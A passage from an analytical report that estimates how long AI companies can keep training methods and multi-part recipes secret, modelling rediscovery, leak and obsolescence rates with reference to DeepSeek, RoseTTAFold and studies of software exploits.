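| A large recipe of many parts, such as data filtering | 0.15 to 0.6 for each part | 0.05 to 0.2 | 10 months to 3.5 years until half the parts are out | How much of the recipe a rival needs |

For visible ideas, the average of 141 days for DeepSeek and RoseTTAFold implies a rediscovery rate of about 2.6 a year, with a range on either side. The 141 days are counted from release, so any time the company held the method before then is additional.

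For ideas with no outward sign, the rediscovery rate *r* runs from near the RAND rates for software flaws to near Chrome's first-month rate. Rediscovery matters more here than leaks. With the leak rate *l* at 0.1, raising *r* from 0.1 to 1 cuts the median time a method stays secret from 3.5 years to under eight months. Raising *l* from 0.1 to 0.5 with *r* at 0.1 cuts it only to 14 months.

The rates for a large recipe are the least certain, because no study has measured how quickly rivals find its parts. Its secrecy also ends gradually, unless a thief copies the whole file. If a recipe has 50 parts and rivals find each at the same rate, finding all 50 takes about six times as long as finding half. Since the benefits of different improvements overlap, half the parts may be enough for a rival to catch up.

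These ranges don't account for a method going out of date, which can end its value while it is still secret. Including this adds a third rate to the formula. If something better replaces a method after two years on average, that rate is 0.5 a year. The range for ideas with no outward sign then shrinks from 6 months–3.5 years to 4–12 months, and the range for recipes shrinks to 6–12 months. The longest estimates fall most because they assumed that rivals and leaks would end secrecy slowly.

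Withheld AI methods may well lose their value most often by becoming outdated. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the software maker had changed the code, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. Some AI methods stay useful for far longer than two years, though. Developers still build language models on the 2017 transformer, so a company that had kept it secret would have faced little risk of it becoming outdated.
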